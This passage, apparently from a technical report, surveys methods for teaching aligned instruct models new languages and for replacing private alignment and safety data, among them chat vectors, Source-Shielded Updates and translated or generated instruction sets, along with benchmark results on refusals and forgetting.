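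The resulting model was somewhat less safe than Meta's. It refused 80 per cent of jailbreaks in the TrustLLM benchmark, against 93 per cent for Meta's model, so nearly three times as many succeeded. For openly harmful requests, the figures were 80 and 85 per cent. The few refusals in the data may have been enough to teach the model most of its tendency to refuse, or the base model may already have learned some of it from chatbot conversations on the web.

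### Asking for safety examples directly

A team can collect more refusal examples by prompting the model to write risky requests. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) did this to protect instruct models during further fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals even when the new data are harmless. They prompted each model to write requests on particular safety topics and then answer them. They used a classifier to identify unsafe answers and rewrote these as safe ones. They then fine-tuned the models on tasks such as mathematics, including one safety example in every ten training examples.

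To explain when such data can replace the original, Fang and colleagues split the difference between the two datasets into two parts:

D(original data ‖ generated data) = D(original requests ‖ generated requests) + average of D(original answers ‖ model's answers).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, and the average is over the original requests. So generated data can fail because the model writes the wrong requests or because it answers them differently from its training examples. Fang and colleagues argue that both parts are small, but they could measure this only for OLMo 2, the one model in their study with public alignment data. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the generated requests scored 0.455 and the requests with their answers scored 0.646. Three public safety datasets averaged 0.293 for requests and 0.244 for requests with answers.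 The generated data were clearly closer to the original data than the public datasets were, but a score of 0.455 means that many differences could remain.

The table shows the percentage of risky requests that received an unsafe answer after fine-tuning, averaged over five tasks:

| Safety examples mixed in | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 |
| Original alignment data | 0.60 | Not public |
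| Generated, unprocessed | 0.55 | 5.91 |
| Generated and filtered, unsafe answers removed | 0.55 | 4.99 |
| Generated and filtered, unsafe answers rewritten | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Aegis (public dataset) | 2.53 | 3.62 |
| BeaverTails (public dataset) | 14.01 | 31.60 |

For OLMo 2, the generated data protected the model as well as the original data did. This is the most direct evidence that a substitute can work for safety, but the test was fairly easy because OLMo 2 gave few unsafe answers even with no safety examples mixed in.

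Llama 3 had more alignment to lose, and the unprocessed data barely helped. Almost all of the improvement came from rewriting the unsafe answers, which made up less than 10 per cent of the generated data. The final score of 0.58 therefore shows that the rewritten answers work well, but not that Fang and colleagues recovered Meta's. In one case, they counted it as a failure when Llama 3 agreed to write a vivid murder scene for a crime novel. Many novelists would call that the right answer, and Meta may have intended it. The study measured unsafe answers and task accuracy, so its results wouldn't show whether a model had started to refuse harmless requests.

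The amount of safety data also matters. When Fang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on school mathematics, raising the share of safety data from 10 to 30 per cent increased unsafe answers on one jailbreak test from 0.86 to 8.07 per cent. They suggest the extra data added noise. A team using this method would have to test several proportions.

### The missing human judgements

None of these methods recovers the preference pairs that Meta's annotators created. As a substitute, Xu and colleagues generated five answers to each request with Llama 3 and paired the ones that a public reward model scored highest and lowest. DPO on 100,000 such pairs raised the Arena-Hard score from 18.9 to 35.7, well above the 20.6 that Meta's model scored. The human judgements were therefore replaceable for chat scores. But the new pairs reflect the public reward model's scores, and Meta's annotators might have chosen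 differently.

The instruct model's answers reflect the annotators' choices overall, but they don't show which answers the annotators rejected, or why. Even the original pairs wouldn't fully explain the choices, since many scoring rules can fit the same preferences, as *Learning from Failures* (2025) points out. An annotator who chose a short, polite email over a long, threatening one may have cared about the length, the tone or both.

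The original pairs would still help someone find out where a model's behaviour came from. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) describes how the company Goodfire used the institute's public post-training data and models to trace an unwanted behaviour. Pairs that a different judge chose after Llama 3's release may train another model well, but they can't show how Llama 3 acquired its behaviour.

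## Teaching an aligned model a new language without its alignment data

A team that wants Llama to answer questions in Basque or Igbo can start from the base model or the instruct model. It can train the base model on text in the new language and then align it with SFT and preference training, but alignment takes a large set of instructions and answers, which most languages don't have. The instruct model already follows instructions and refuses some requests, but training it on the new text may erase those abilities.

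Outsiders who start from a base model usually replace the missing alignment data with translated data. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024), for example, tested instruction tuning on English datasets machine-translated into Basque.

### What raw text does to an instruct model

Continued pre-training uses text such as news articles and web pages. This text rarely consists of a request followed by an assistant's answer, and it lacks the chat template's special tokens. Training adjusts the weights to predict this text better, and the loss doesn't measure any harm to the model's answers. With enough training, an instruct model can drift back towards behaving like a base model.

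Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and measured the effects:

| Measure | Llama 2 7B base | Llama 2 7B Chat | Chat after Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in Chinese to Chinese prompts | 79.5% | 1.0% | 83.5% |
| Repeated four-token sequences, Chinese prompts | 79.6% | 10.3% | 55.2% |
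| Toxic output, Chinese | 24.8% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Toxic output, English | 20.3% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions), English | 46.5 | 46.6 | 49.1 |

The model learned to reply in Chinese, but it often repeated itself. It retained most of its knowledge but became less aligned, though it was still much less toxic than the base version. Testing toxicity only in English would have revealed almost none of this decline in alignment.

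Li and Lee also tried freezing some layers, or training low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of added ones. The adapters protected the alignment mainly by limiting how much the model learned. At a low learning rate, the model with adapters produced toxic Chinese text only 0.8 per cent of the time, but it replied in Chinese to only 29 per cent of Chinese prompts. At ten times that learning rate, it replied in Chinese to 91 per cent, and toxic output rose to 8 per cent.

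### Replay with original or generated data

The obvious remedy for catastrophic forgetting is replay, mixing some of the old training data into the new. Outsiders can't do this with Llama because its alignment data is private. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) points out that poor documentation of training data rules out replay for many other models too.

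Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that having the original data matters less than it might seem. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a public set of instructions that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model, and then on a second instruction set. The second round lowered the average score on general tests from 51.9 to 45.2. Replaying some of the earlier data raised it to only 48.1. Two methods did better without replay: one based on averaging weights reached 51.0, and one that looks for weights where small changes do little harm reached 52.2. A larger share of old data might have helped more, and the second dataset was not in a new language.

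The most thorough test of using replay with substitute data to teach a new language is a study of Basque by Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*. They used Magpie to generate English requests and answers from Llama 3.1's instruct model, then mixed 1 million of these with about 3.5 billion tokens of Basque text. They trained 17 versions of the 8B model, varying the starting point and data mixture.

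| 8B model | Basque tests, average | School mathematics in English | School mathematics in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, unchanged | 51.8 | 87.2 | 78.8 |
| Instruct, trained on Basque text | 62.7 | 68.4 | 61.2 |
| Instruct, trained on Basque text and generated English examples | 64.2 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Base, trained on Basque text and generated English examples | 60.9 | 79.2 | 63.6 |

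Training the instruct model on Basque text alone lowered its English mathematics score by 18.8 points, and adding the generated examples recovered 12.8 of them. Spanish scores recovered by a similar amount, even though the examples were in English.

The recovery was uneven. On two English common-sense tests, the model trained with the generated examples scored 6 to 7 points lower than the one trained on Basque text alone. The examples covered general requests, code, mathematics, arithmetic and translation, so training on them may have preserved those skills while weakening others. The model trained with 4 million examples instead of 1 million had nearly the same benchmark scores, and its answers were worse in a small internal comparison.

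Sainz and colleagues also collected 12,890 judgements from about 1,680 Basque speakers. Adding instructions to the Basque text raised the instruct model's rating by nearly 100 points. By the study's formula, a 100-point lead means winning about 56 per cent of comparisons, so the gain was useful but modest. Training on Basque text made a much larger difference. The unchanged instruct model was rated 722, and the version trained on Basque text and English examples was rated 1,038.

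In the study, versions built on the instruct model beat those built on the base model in both the benchmarks and the human ratings. Teaching the base model Basque first and instructions afterwards was no better than teaching both at once. Xu and colleagues had used Magpie data to bring a base model close to Meta's instruct model in English, but that approach worked less well for Basque. The instruct model's weights seem to contain something useful that a base model doesn't learn from the generated examples.

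The safety results are harder to interpret. Annotators checked the answers to a set of 50 safe and unsafe prompts, and found these rates of unsafe answers to the unsafe ones:

| Model | Basque | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, unchanged | 8% | 4% |
| 8B Instruct, adapted with English examples | 24% | 16% |
| 8B base, adapted with English examples | 44% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, unchanged | 20% | 8% |
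| 70B Instruct, adapted with English examples | 4% | 4% |

The unchanged 8B model looks safe in Basque partly because it understood the language poorly and gave incoherent but harmless answers. Every rate is a multiple of 4 per cent, which suggests about 25 unsafe prompts. If so, the 8B model's rise from 4 to 16 per cent in English is a difference of three answers. The 20-point gap between the two adapted 8B models in Basque is better evidence that the instruct model's refusals at least partly carried over.

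Each 8B run with Basque text and English examples took about 1,930 GPU-hours, or roughly $3,900 at $2 an hour. The 70B run took 16,000 GPU-hours, or about $32,000. The team trained the 70B model without using Basque instructions or Meta's alignment data, and it scored 1,141 points in the human ratings, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1,153.

### The chat vector

Another approach is to train the base model on the new language and then add the alignment by arithmetic. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, subtract the weights of the original base model from those of its instruct version:

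τ = θ_instruct − θ_base

The result, τ, is the chat vector, which records how much post-training changed each weight. They then add it to the base model that has been through continued pre-training (CP) in the new language:

θ_new = θ_CP + τ

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.62 in the instruct model, so its entry in the chat vector is 0.12. If training the base model on Chinese text moves that weight to 0.47, the final model gets 0.47 + 0.12 = 0.59. Repeating this for every weight takes no further training and no alignment data. The method assumes that the changes for language and for alignment are separate enough to add together, and so far researchers can test this only by trying it.

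Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. For comparison, they fine-tuned some versions on about 80,000 Chinese instructions and answers written by GPT-4. GPT-4 graded the models' answers out of 10, and GPT-3.5 judged their safety.

| Model | Answer quality | Unsafe answers, insults | Unsafe answers, crime | Safety prompts answered in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
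| Base + Chinese text + chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% | 62.6% |
| Base + Chinese text + fine-tuning | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% | 99.9% |
| Base + Chinese text + fine-tuning + chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Chat model + Chinese text + fine-tuning | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% | 99.9% |

Adding the chat vector produced better answers than fine-tuning on 80,000 Chinese examples, and far fewer unsafe ones. It also preserved most of the chat model's English performance. In a separate test with 7B models, Llama 2 Chat scored 7.91 on English questions. A base model trained on Chinese text scored 7.04 when the chat vector was added and 1.64 when it was fine-tuned on Chinese examples instead.

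The main problem was that models with the chat vector often replied in English. A different Chinese version of Llama answered only 20.9 per cent of the safety prompts in Chinese. In the table from Li and Lee's study, the Llama 2 base model usually replied in Chinese when prompted in Chinese, and the chat model almost never did. This suggests that the difference between their weights, which is the chat vector, includes a strong preference for English.

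Halving the chat vector made the other Chinese model answer 99.9 per cent of the safety prompts in Chinese, but removed much of its alignment. Its quality score fell from 7.07 to 4.61, and its unsafe answers about insults rose from 2.5 to 47.5 per cent. With half the vector, a version already fine-tuned on Chinese instructions always replied in Chinese, scored 7.89, and gave unsafe answers about insults 1.5 per cent of the time. The chat vector therefore works best for a team that has some instruction data in the new language, though that data need not include human preferences.

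Huang and colleagues used the chat vector to make an aligned Chinese model, but they could not compare it with the method it replaces, which is to repeat Llama 2's preference training on the Chinese model. Meta had not released the data for that training, so they could not find out how much alignment they had lost.

The chat vector also needs both sets of weights, which some developers don't publish. Microsoft withheld the base models of Phi-3 and Phi-4 for safety reasons, and the European index found no page for a Llama 3.3 base model. For such cases, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, developed ElChat, which needs only the instruct model:

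1. They add up to 10,000 tokens for the new language to the model's vocabulary and train on raw text. The new tokens make the model faster as well as more fluent. Without them, Qwen2.5 takes 3.48 times as many steps to process Amharic.
2. They merge each layer of the adapted model with the same layer of the original instruct model, a kind of weighted average.
3. They copy back the original weights for the chat template's special tokens, which help trigger the model's behaviour as an assistant.

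In tests on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with seven languages, ElChat preserved English chat and instruction-following abilities better than the chat vector did, and was competitive in the new languages.

### How Source-Shielded Updates protect a model

Both ElChat and the chat vector restore alignment after the language training. Much the same team later argued that such repairs leave too much damage, and that it is better to protect the important weights beforehand. Their method, Source-Shielded Updates, is the subject of Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. It has four steps:

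1. Run 500 examples of instruction data through the instruct model. These are the calibration data. Record the inputs that reach each weight matrix, the grid of numbers by which a layer multiplies its inputs.
2. Score each weight as s_ij = |θ_ij| · ‖X_j‖. Here θ_ij is the weight in row i and column j, and ‖X_j‖ is the norm of input j, found by squaring all its recorded values, adding them up and taking the square root. A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is often strong.
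3. Add up the scores in each column, and freeze the half of the columns with the highest totals.
4. Train the remaining columns on 200 million tokens of raw text in the new language. The parts of the model that convert tokens to numbers and back are not frozen.

A small matrix with two rows and four columns shows how the choice works:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
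| Weights in row 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Weights in row 2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Norm of the input | 10 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Column total | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The total for column 1 is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 8.0. The method freezes columns 1 and 4 and trains columns 2 and 3. Column 3 has the largest weights, but its input is weak whenever the model handles instructions, so changing those weights should do little harm. A team without calibration data might choose by weight size alone, in which case it would freeze columns 1 and 3 and leave column 4 unprotected.

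Freezing a column of the layer's weight matrix fixes how one input contributes to every output, but the outputs can still change through the other columns. Yamaguchi and colleagues say that this keeps one of the layer's outputs unchanged, which isn't correct for the matrix they describe. The experiments still support freezing columns. After training on Igbo, a model with frozen columns scored 67.0 on the instruction test IFEval, compared with 54.8 for frozen rows and 45.7 for frozen individual weights.

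The calculation adds very little to the total time. Scoring a 7B model took about 95 seconds on one GPU, while the training took about nine and a half hours.

### Results for five languages

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the method on the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 Instruct. They adapted each model separately to Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. English is at least 840 times as common as any of these in Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied most of OLMo 2's pre-training text.

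Ordinary training of all the weights lowered English chat and instruction-following scores by an average of 34.1 per cent for the 7B model and 32.3 per cent for the 13B. With Source-Shielded Updates, they fell by 5.9 and 4.7 per cent. The table gives the 7B model's scores, averaged over the five languages, and includes AdaLoRA, a version of low-rank adapters.

| Test | Original model | Full training | AdaLoRA | Source-Shielded Updates |
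|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions), English | 67.5 | 45.6 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat), English | 32.6 | 10.4 | 24.6 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), English | 79.6 | 60.8 | 72.1 | 75.2 |
| Safety, English | 85.1 | 79.7 | 82.4 | 85.0 |
| Translation from English | 20.1 | 30.7 | 19.9 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension, new language | 33.4 | 39.3 | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Exam questions, new language | 30.4 | 32.5 | 29.9 | 33.3 |

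AdaLoRA forgot fairly little, with an average loss of 9.0 per cent on chat and instructions, but its translations into the new languages were no better than the original model's. Source-Shielded Updates generally matched full training on the new languages while keeping most of the model's abilities in English. However, for translation into Amharic, the 7B model scored 9.0 with this method and 12.1 with full training.

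Some of the damage from less selective methods is visible in the answers. When asked in English how to care for a wooden table, a model adapted to Igbo by freezing randomly chosen matrices replied in a mixture of English and Igbo. With that method, 6.4 per cent of answers to English requests mixed languages or were entirely in the new language, compared with 1.0 per cent with Source-Shielded Updates.

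The new-language scores are still low. The adapted model scored 40.3 per cent on the reading test, where guessing among the four options would give about 25 per cent. In English it scored 86.9 per cent. A team adapting a model to Igbo this way would get better translations, but the model's reading comprehension in Igbo would still be poor.

The safety scores come only from English tests. The 7B model's score barely fell, and the 13B model's fell from 82.1 to 80.5, compared with 73.7 after full training. These scores don't measure whether the adapted models refuse dangerous requests in Hausa, which is worth checking because Meta found that safety training in English transferred poorly to other languages.

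Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the models could follow instructions in the new languages by asking, in each language, for translations from English. They counted an answer as correct if it was in the right language, had the right number of sentences and ended with the right punctuation. For Nepali, the original 7B model succeeded 45.0 per cent of the time, the fully trained one 1.4 per cent and the protected one 43.7 per cent. The protected model did better than the original in Igbo (90.6 per cent against 79.8) but worse in Hausa (63.4 against 76.9). Protecting the weights seems to preserve the model's existing ability without reliably adding to it.

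Freezing more than about 60 per cent of the columns favours the old abilities, and freezing less than 40 per cent favours the new language. Training on less text also helps preserve the old abilities. With 20 million tokens of Igbo instead of 200 million, the IFEval score after full training was 64.5 instead of 36.9, although translation into Igbo improved less.

Newer models may also be less fragile. Full training on 200 million tokens of Igbo lowered Olmo 3 7B Instruct's IFEval score only from 79.7 to 71.7. Source-Shielded Updates kept it at 79.9, but the mathematics score still fell from 85.3 to 77.7.

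### Calibrating with public data

Yamaguchi and colleagues drew the 500 calibration examples for their main experiments from OLMo 2's SFT data. Nobody outside Meta could do that for Llama, so the team repeated the experiment with examples from Alpaca. They also tried two ways of choosing columns without calibration data. All the adapted models in the table are 7B models trained on Igbo.

| How the columns were chosen | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | Safety | Translation into Igbo | Reading in Igbo |
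|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2's SFT data | 67.0 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 85.1 | 37.1 | 40.1 |
| Alpaca | 67.3 | 24.0 | 75.0 | 84.9 | 37.1 | 39.4 |
| At random | 56.4 | 12.5 | 68.0 | 83.8 | 37.3 | 40.1 |
| By size of weights alone | 49.7 | 8.9 | 63.8 | 82.8 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Original model, not adapted | 67.5 | 32.6 | 79.6 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 30.1 |

Choosing columns with Alpaca as the calibration data worked as well as using the original data, and no score differed by more than one point. Choosing them without any calibration data was much worse for chat and instructions, though not for Igbo. In another test, 128 examples from the original data did about as well as 500. So the method needs some instruction data, but apparently not much of it, and not the developer's own.

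This is direct evidence that a public dataset can substitute for missing alignment data, because OLMo 2's openness allowed a comparison with its actual alignment data. But the calibration examples are only used to rank inputs by how strong they are when the model handles instructions, and many instruction datasets might give nearly the same ranking. The model never trains on the examples, so the result doesn't show that training OLMo 2's base model on Alpaca would produce an equally good assistant.

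The comparison provides the least evidence about refusals. Even choosing columns at random lowered the safety score by only 1.3 points, and full training on Igbo lowered it by 3.5, so any difference between calibration sets was likely to be small. Llama 3 would be a harder test, because it gave far more unsafe answers than OLMo 2 after the fine-tuning in Fang and colleagues' experiments. A general calibration set like Alpaca might fail to identify the weights behind Llama's refusals, so a team could add safety prompts as a precaution.

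The test also covered only one model, one language and one substitute. A team adapting Llama can't repeat the comparison. It can still calibrate with Alpaca, or with examples that Llama generates through Magpie, and measure how much of the original behaviour the adapted model keeps.

### Methods from 2026

Recent work has looked for ways to protect a model without calibration data. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, trained the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B on 25 billion tokens in 32 languages. Its reading comprehension got worse, even in those languages, so starting from a base model doesn't avoid forgetting. Restoring the original weights in six of the 34 layers, near the middle, raised reading accuracy by 5.9 points.

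The same change lowered translation scores by 3.5 points. Restoring six layers near the end instead lowered them by 18.5 points and barely affected reading. Ahuja and Blevins conclude that the layers worth protecting depend on the task. They didn't study an instruct model, so a team would have to find out which layers matter for refusals. It could do this with the two sets of weights and a safety test, without the alignment data.

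Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, changed the training signal instead of which weights could be updated. They gave Qwen3-4B a short round of SFT on 5,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning, scoring each answer by how close its meaning was to a reference, regardless of wording. They added a second reward for not mixing scripts, because the model could otherwise score well by mixing languages.

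After training on translation between Tibetan and Chinese, the model scored 5.15 points higher on a Chinese reading test with this method than with SFT. But the method needs reference answers and an embedding model that handles Tibetan, so a team with only raw text can't use it. The "alignment tax" in the title refers to a loss of general ability, and a reading test doesn't measure whether the model still refuses the requests it was trained to refuse.

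*Preserve to Expand* (2026) tested Source-Shielded Updates on a harder case, adding Slovenian to a speech recognition model. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's average error rate on five other languages from 36.9 to 105.6 per cent. (The rate can exceed 100 because a transcript can contain extra words.) With Source-Shielded Updates alone, the rate was still 99.3 per cent. Combining it with model merging lowered the rate to 58.0 per cent, though the error rate in Slovenian was slightly higher, at 43.7 per cent instead of 38.5.

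The result suggests that freezing half the columns is not always enough and that combining methods may work better, although transcribing speech is very different from following instructions. Yamaguchi and colleagues left combining their method with replay and merging for future work, and didn't test it against the chat vector or ElChat. A team adapting Llama would have to compare these methods itself, using safety tests in both the new language and English.

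## Making and testing instruction and safety data in the new language

A team that protects an instruct model with Source-Shielded Updates may still need requests and answers in the new language to improve how well the model follows instructions in that language. The team can translate an English set, ask native speakers to write examples, or generate them with an open-weight model. It also needs safety examples and tests, because even harmless training data can change which requests a model refuses.

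### Translating an English set

Translation is usually the quickest way to get a large dataset. If a service charges $20 per million characters, translating 50,000 examples of 600 characters each costs $600. Writing that many by hand would cost $125,000 if each took ten minutes and the writers earned $15 an hour.

Machine translation can be good even in a language with little text online. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), two native speakers of Wolof, a language spoken mainly in Senegal, rated 50 sentences from Google Translate. Their average scores were 4.59 out of 5 for meaning and 4.78 for the quality of the Wolof.

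However, a translated example may no longer work even if every sentence in it is correct. If an English example asks the model to correct a grammatical mistake, the translation may fix the mistake and leave nothing to correct. Two words that rhyme in English may not rhyme in Wolof, and a sentence of exactly ten words may have twelve after translation.

Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026), in *EuroAlpaca*, used a language model to check 51,760 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca for translation problems. The model classed 54.0 per cent as safe to translate in full, 24.6 per cent as having a part that should stay unchanged, such as program code, and 21.4 per cent as needing a new task written in the target language.

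They then fine-tuned four small instruct models in each of 50 European languages. Training on directly translated examples lowered the models' accuracy on checkable instructions by 29.8 per cent relative to the untuned models, while training on the repaired examples raised it by 12.9 per cent. The directly translated examples also brought the models' answers closer to reference answers, so a team that measured only this similarity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

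Translated text also keeps the subject matter of its source and tends to lose local references and idioms, according to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026). A translated Wolof dataset might explain how to roast a Thanksgiving turkey and never mention Tabaski, a major holiday in Senegal. One partial remedy is to have a model rewrite the translated prompts so that they sound natural, which *The Art of Asking* (2025) recommends when there is no native data.

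### Native speakers and open models

Native speakers avoid most of these problems, but their time is expensive. *LuxInstruct* (2025) reduces the work by pairing answers that people wrote in Luxembourgish with instructions in other languages. It reports that the resulting data is of higher quality than machine-translated data, and suggests that models trained on it could also perform better.

Volunteers can also supply prompts. Sainz and colleagues invited Basque speakers to compare chatbots over 14 days, and collected both their real requests and their judgements. Most participants had a university degree, so their requests may not represent those of Basque speakers in general. The team also offered prizes, which attracted some people who submitted careless judgements to win, and the team had to find and ban them.

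An open model can generate examples for about a dollar per thousand, judging by the cost of Magpie with Llama 3 70B, but the examples will be bad if the model writes the new language badly. Sainz and colleagues therefore generated requests and answers in English and translated them with a Llama base model that they had already trained on Basque text. About 1 per cent of the translations contained endlessly repeated text. Others changed the task slightly. For instance, a request to translate a sentence into English became a request to translate it into Basque.

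| Source | Main cost | Typical faults | How to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated English set | Translation and review | Broken tasks, translated phrasing, foreign assumptions | Native speakers read whole examples; programs check word counts, labels and code |
| Native speakers | Working hours | Few examples, a narrow range of writers, careless entries | Compare writers and topics with the intended users; a second speaker reads a sample |
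| Open-weight model | Computing and review | Repetition, mixed languages, mistakes about local culture | Programs identify the language and count repeated phrases; native speakers check facts |

A machine translator that works well in one language may not work well in another. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), native speakers checked a tenth of the machine translations in each of eight languages. They found 17 per cent of the Irish examples inaccurate, but no more than 2 per cent in any other language.

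### What worked for Basque

Sainz and colleagues compared English instructions with Basque translations of them. All the models in the table started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Training data added | Basque tests, average | School mathematics in Basque |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 45.6 |
| Basque instructions | 56.8 | 27.2 |
| Basque text | 62.7 | 48.4 |
| Basque text and English instructions | 64.2 | 54.0 |
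| Basque text and Basque instructions | 63.7 | 46.4 |
| Basque text and both sets of instructions | 64.2 | 50.8 |

Ordinary Basque text helped far more than translated instructions, and training on the translated instructions alone made the model much worse at mathematics. Human judges saw little difference between the last three models, rating them at 1,038, 1,050 and 1,050 with a margin of about 13 points. Sainz and colleagues prefer using both languages because that mix worked well with every starting model. A team with little money could probably skip the translation and use English instructions.

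The human judges scored content and language separately. Their rankings agreed closely with average scores on Basque tests, especially tests written in Basque rather than translated from English. Average scores on English tests didn't reliably predict what Basque speakers preferred.

A second Basque project, *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, relied much more on translation. Its developers machine-translated two instruction datasets and a set of preference pairs, and a native speaker graded each model's answers to 100 requests.

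| 8B model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, unchanged | 6 | 26 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct + 61,135 translated preference pairs | 2 | 25 | 73 |
| Base + 518,000 translated instructions | 14 | 34 | 52 |
| Base + Basque text + 9,500 translated instructions | 15 | 33 | 52 |
| Base + Basque text + 518,000 translated instructions | 23 | 41 | 36 |
| The same model + 61,135 translated preference pairs | 30 | 37 | 33 |

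The best model started from the base version and was trained on Basque before it was trained on instructions. The larger instruction set, written by GPT-4, worked better than the smaller one, which people had curated by hand. The translated preference pairs helped a model already trained on Basque and seemed to harm one that wasn't, though that drop was only four answers. Even the best model did far worse than Llama 3.1 Instruct did in English, where Llama answered 91 of the 100 requests correctly.

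Training the instruct model on Basque text worked best in Sainz and colleagues' larger comparison, but the second project never tried it, so the two projects disagree less about the starting point than they seem to.

### Japanese data from the Swallow project

The Swallow project in Japan translated only the requests, not the answers. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) took the opening requests from real chatbot conversations. Removing duplicate requests and conversations flagged as toxic left 453,889 requests. They translated these into Japanese with DeepL and had open-weight models answer them.

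They had first tested in English whether human-written requests worked better than generated ones. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 49,052 requests, either written by people or generated with Magpie, with Llama 3.1 405B answering both sets. The model trained on human requests scored 6.20 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat test judged by GPT-4, and the model trained on generated requests scored 5.61. In a wider comparison, human requests gave better results for three of four base models. Magpie requests gave better results for OLMo 2, possibly because the Magpie dataset included longer conversations.

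For Japanese, it mattered a great deal which model wrote the answers. The table gives scores on a Japanese version of MT-Bench. Llama 3.1 Swallow is a Llama model with continued pre-training on Japanese text, and llm-jp-3 was developed in Japan.

| Base model | Developer's own instruct version | Trained on answers from Llama 3.1 405B | Trained on answers from Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.65 | 5.05 | 5.64 |
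| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B | 5.33 | 5.18 | 6.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.13 | 5.40 | 6.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.75 | 5.14 | 6.49 |
| llm-jp-3 13B | 5.18 | 4.74 | 5.38 |

Gemma's answers worked better as training data than Llama 405B's for every base model, although Llama 405B is 15 times as large as Gemma and scored only 0.31 points lower on the test itself. This might be partly because Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Japanese. A team choosing a teacher should therefore train a small model on each candidate's answers before generating a full dataset.

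Four of the five models trained on Gemma's answers beat the versions their developers had aligned, so the developers' private data was replaceable for this test. But GPT-4 was the only judge, and it may reward a style that Japanese readers care less about. Training on instructions taught the models little about Japanese history, finance or manners, which they learned instead from continued pre-training on Japanese text.

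Ma and colleagues left safety to later work. They warn that some toxic material remains in the data and that models trained on it need further safety training.

### A case where training failed

Further training doesn't always give better results than using a model as it is. *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?* (Toukmaji and Flanigan, 2025) compared five ways of using English-centred models in Hausa, Luganda, Kinyarwanda, Burmese and Thai. Two of them needed no training. One included solved examples in the new language in the prompt. The other used a translation model to translate the prompt into English and the answer back into the new language.

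The other three methods trained the model on raw text, on raw text with a new vocabulary, or on machine-translated instructions. All three generally did much worse than the methods without training.

To find out why, Toukmaji and Flanigan counted how often each model gave an answer in the required form, such as a 0 or a 1, whether or not it was right. The trained models did this less often and also predicted text in the new language less well, which Toukmaji and Flanigan attribute to catastrophic forgetting.

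The models were Llama 2 7B, MPT-7B and Phi-2, all from 2023, and the Basque projects show that training can work with a newer model. The tests also covered set tasks such as labelling names, not open-ended chat. The two methods without training still take so little work that they are worth trying first. Translating each request into English also lets the model respond in English, where its refusals are likely to be strongest.

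### Refusals before and after training

Even before they are adapted, many instruct models refuse much less often in some languages than in others. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

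| Model | Ten languages common online | Six languages rare online |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 85.6 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 94.5 | 70.3 |

The models refused an average of 9.8 per cent of harmless requests in the rare languages, which were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. GPT-4o mini classified the answers, and its labels matched human judgements on 92.5 per cent of a sample of 600. It wrongly labelled answers as refusals more often than it missed refusals, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower.

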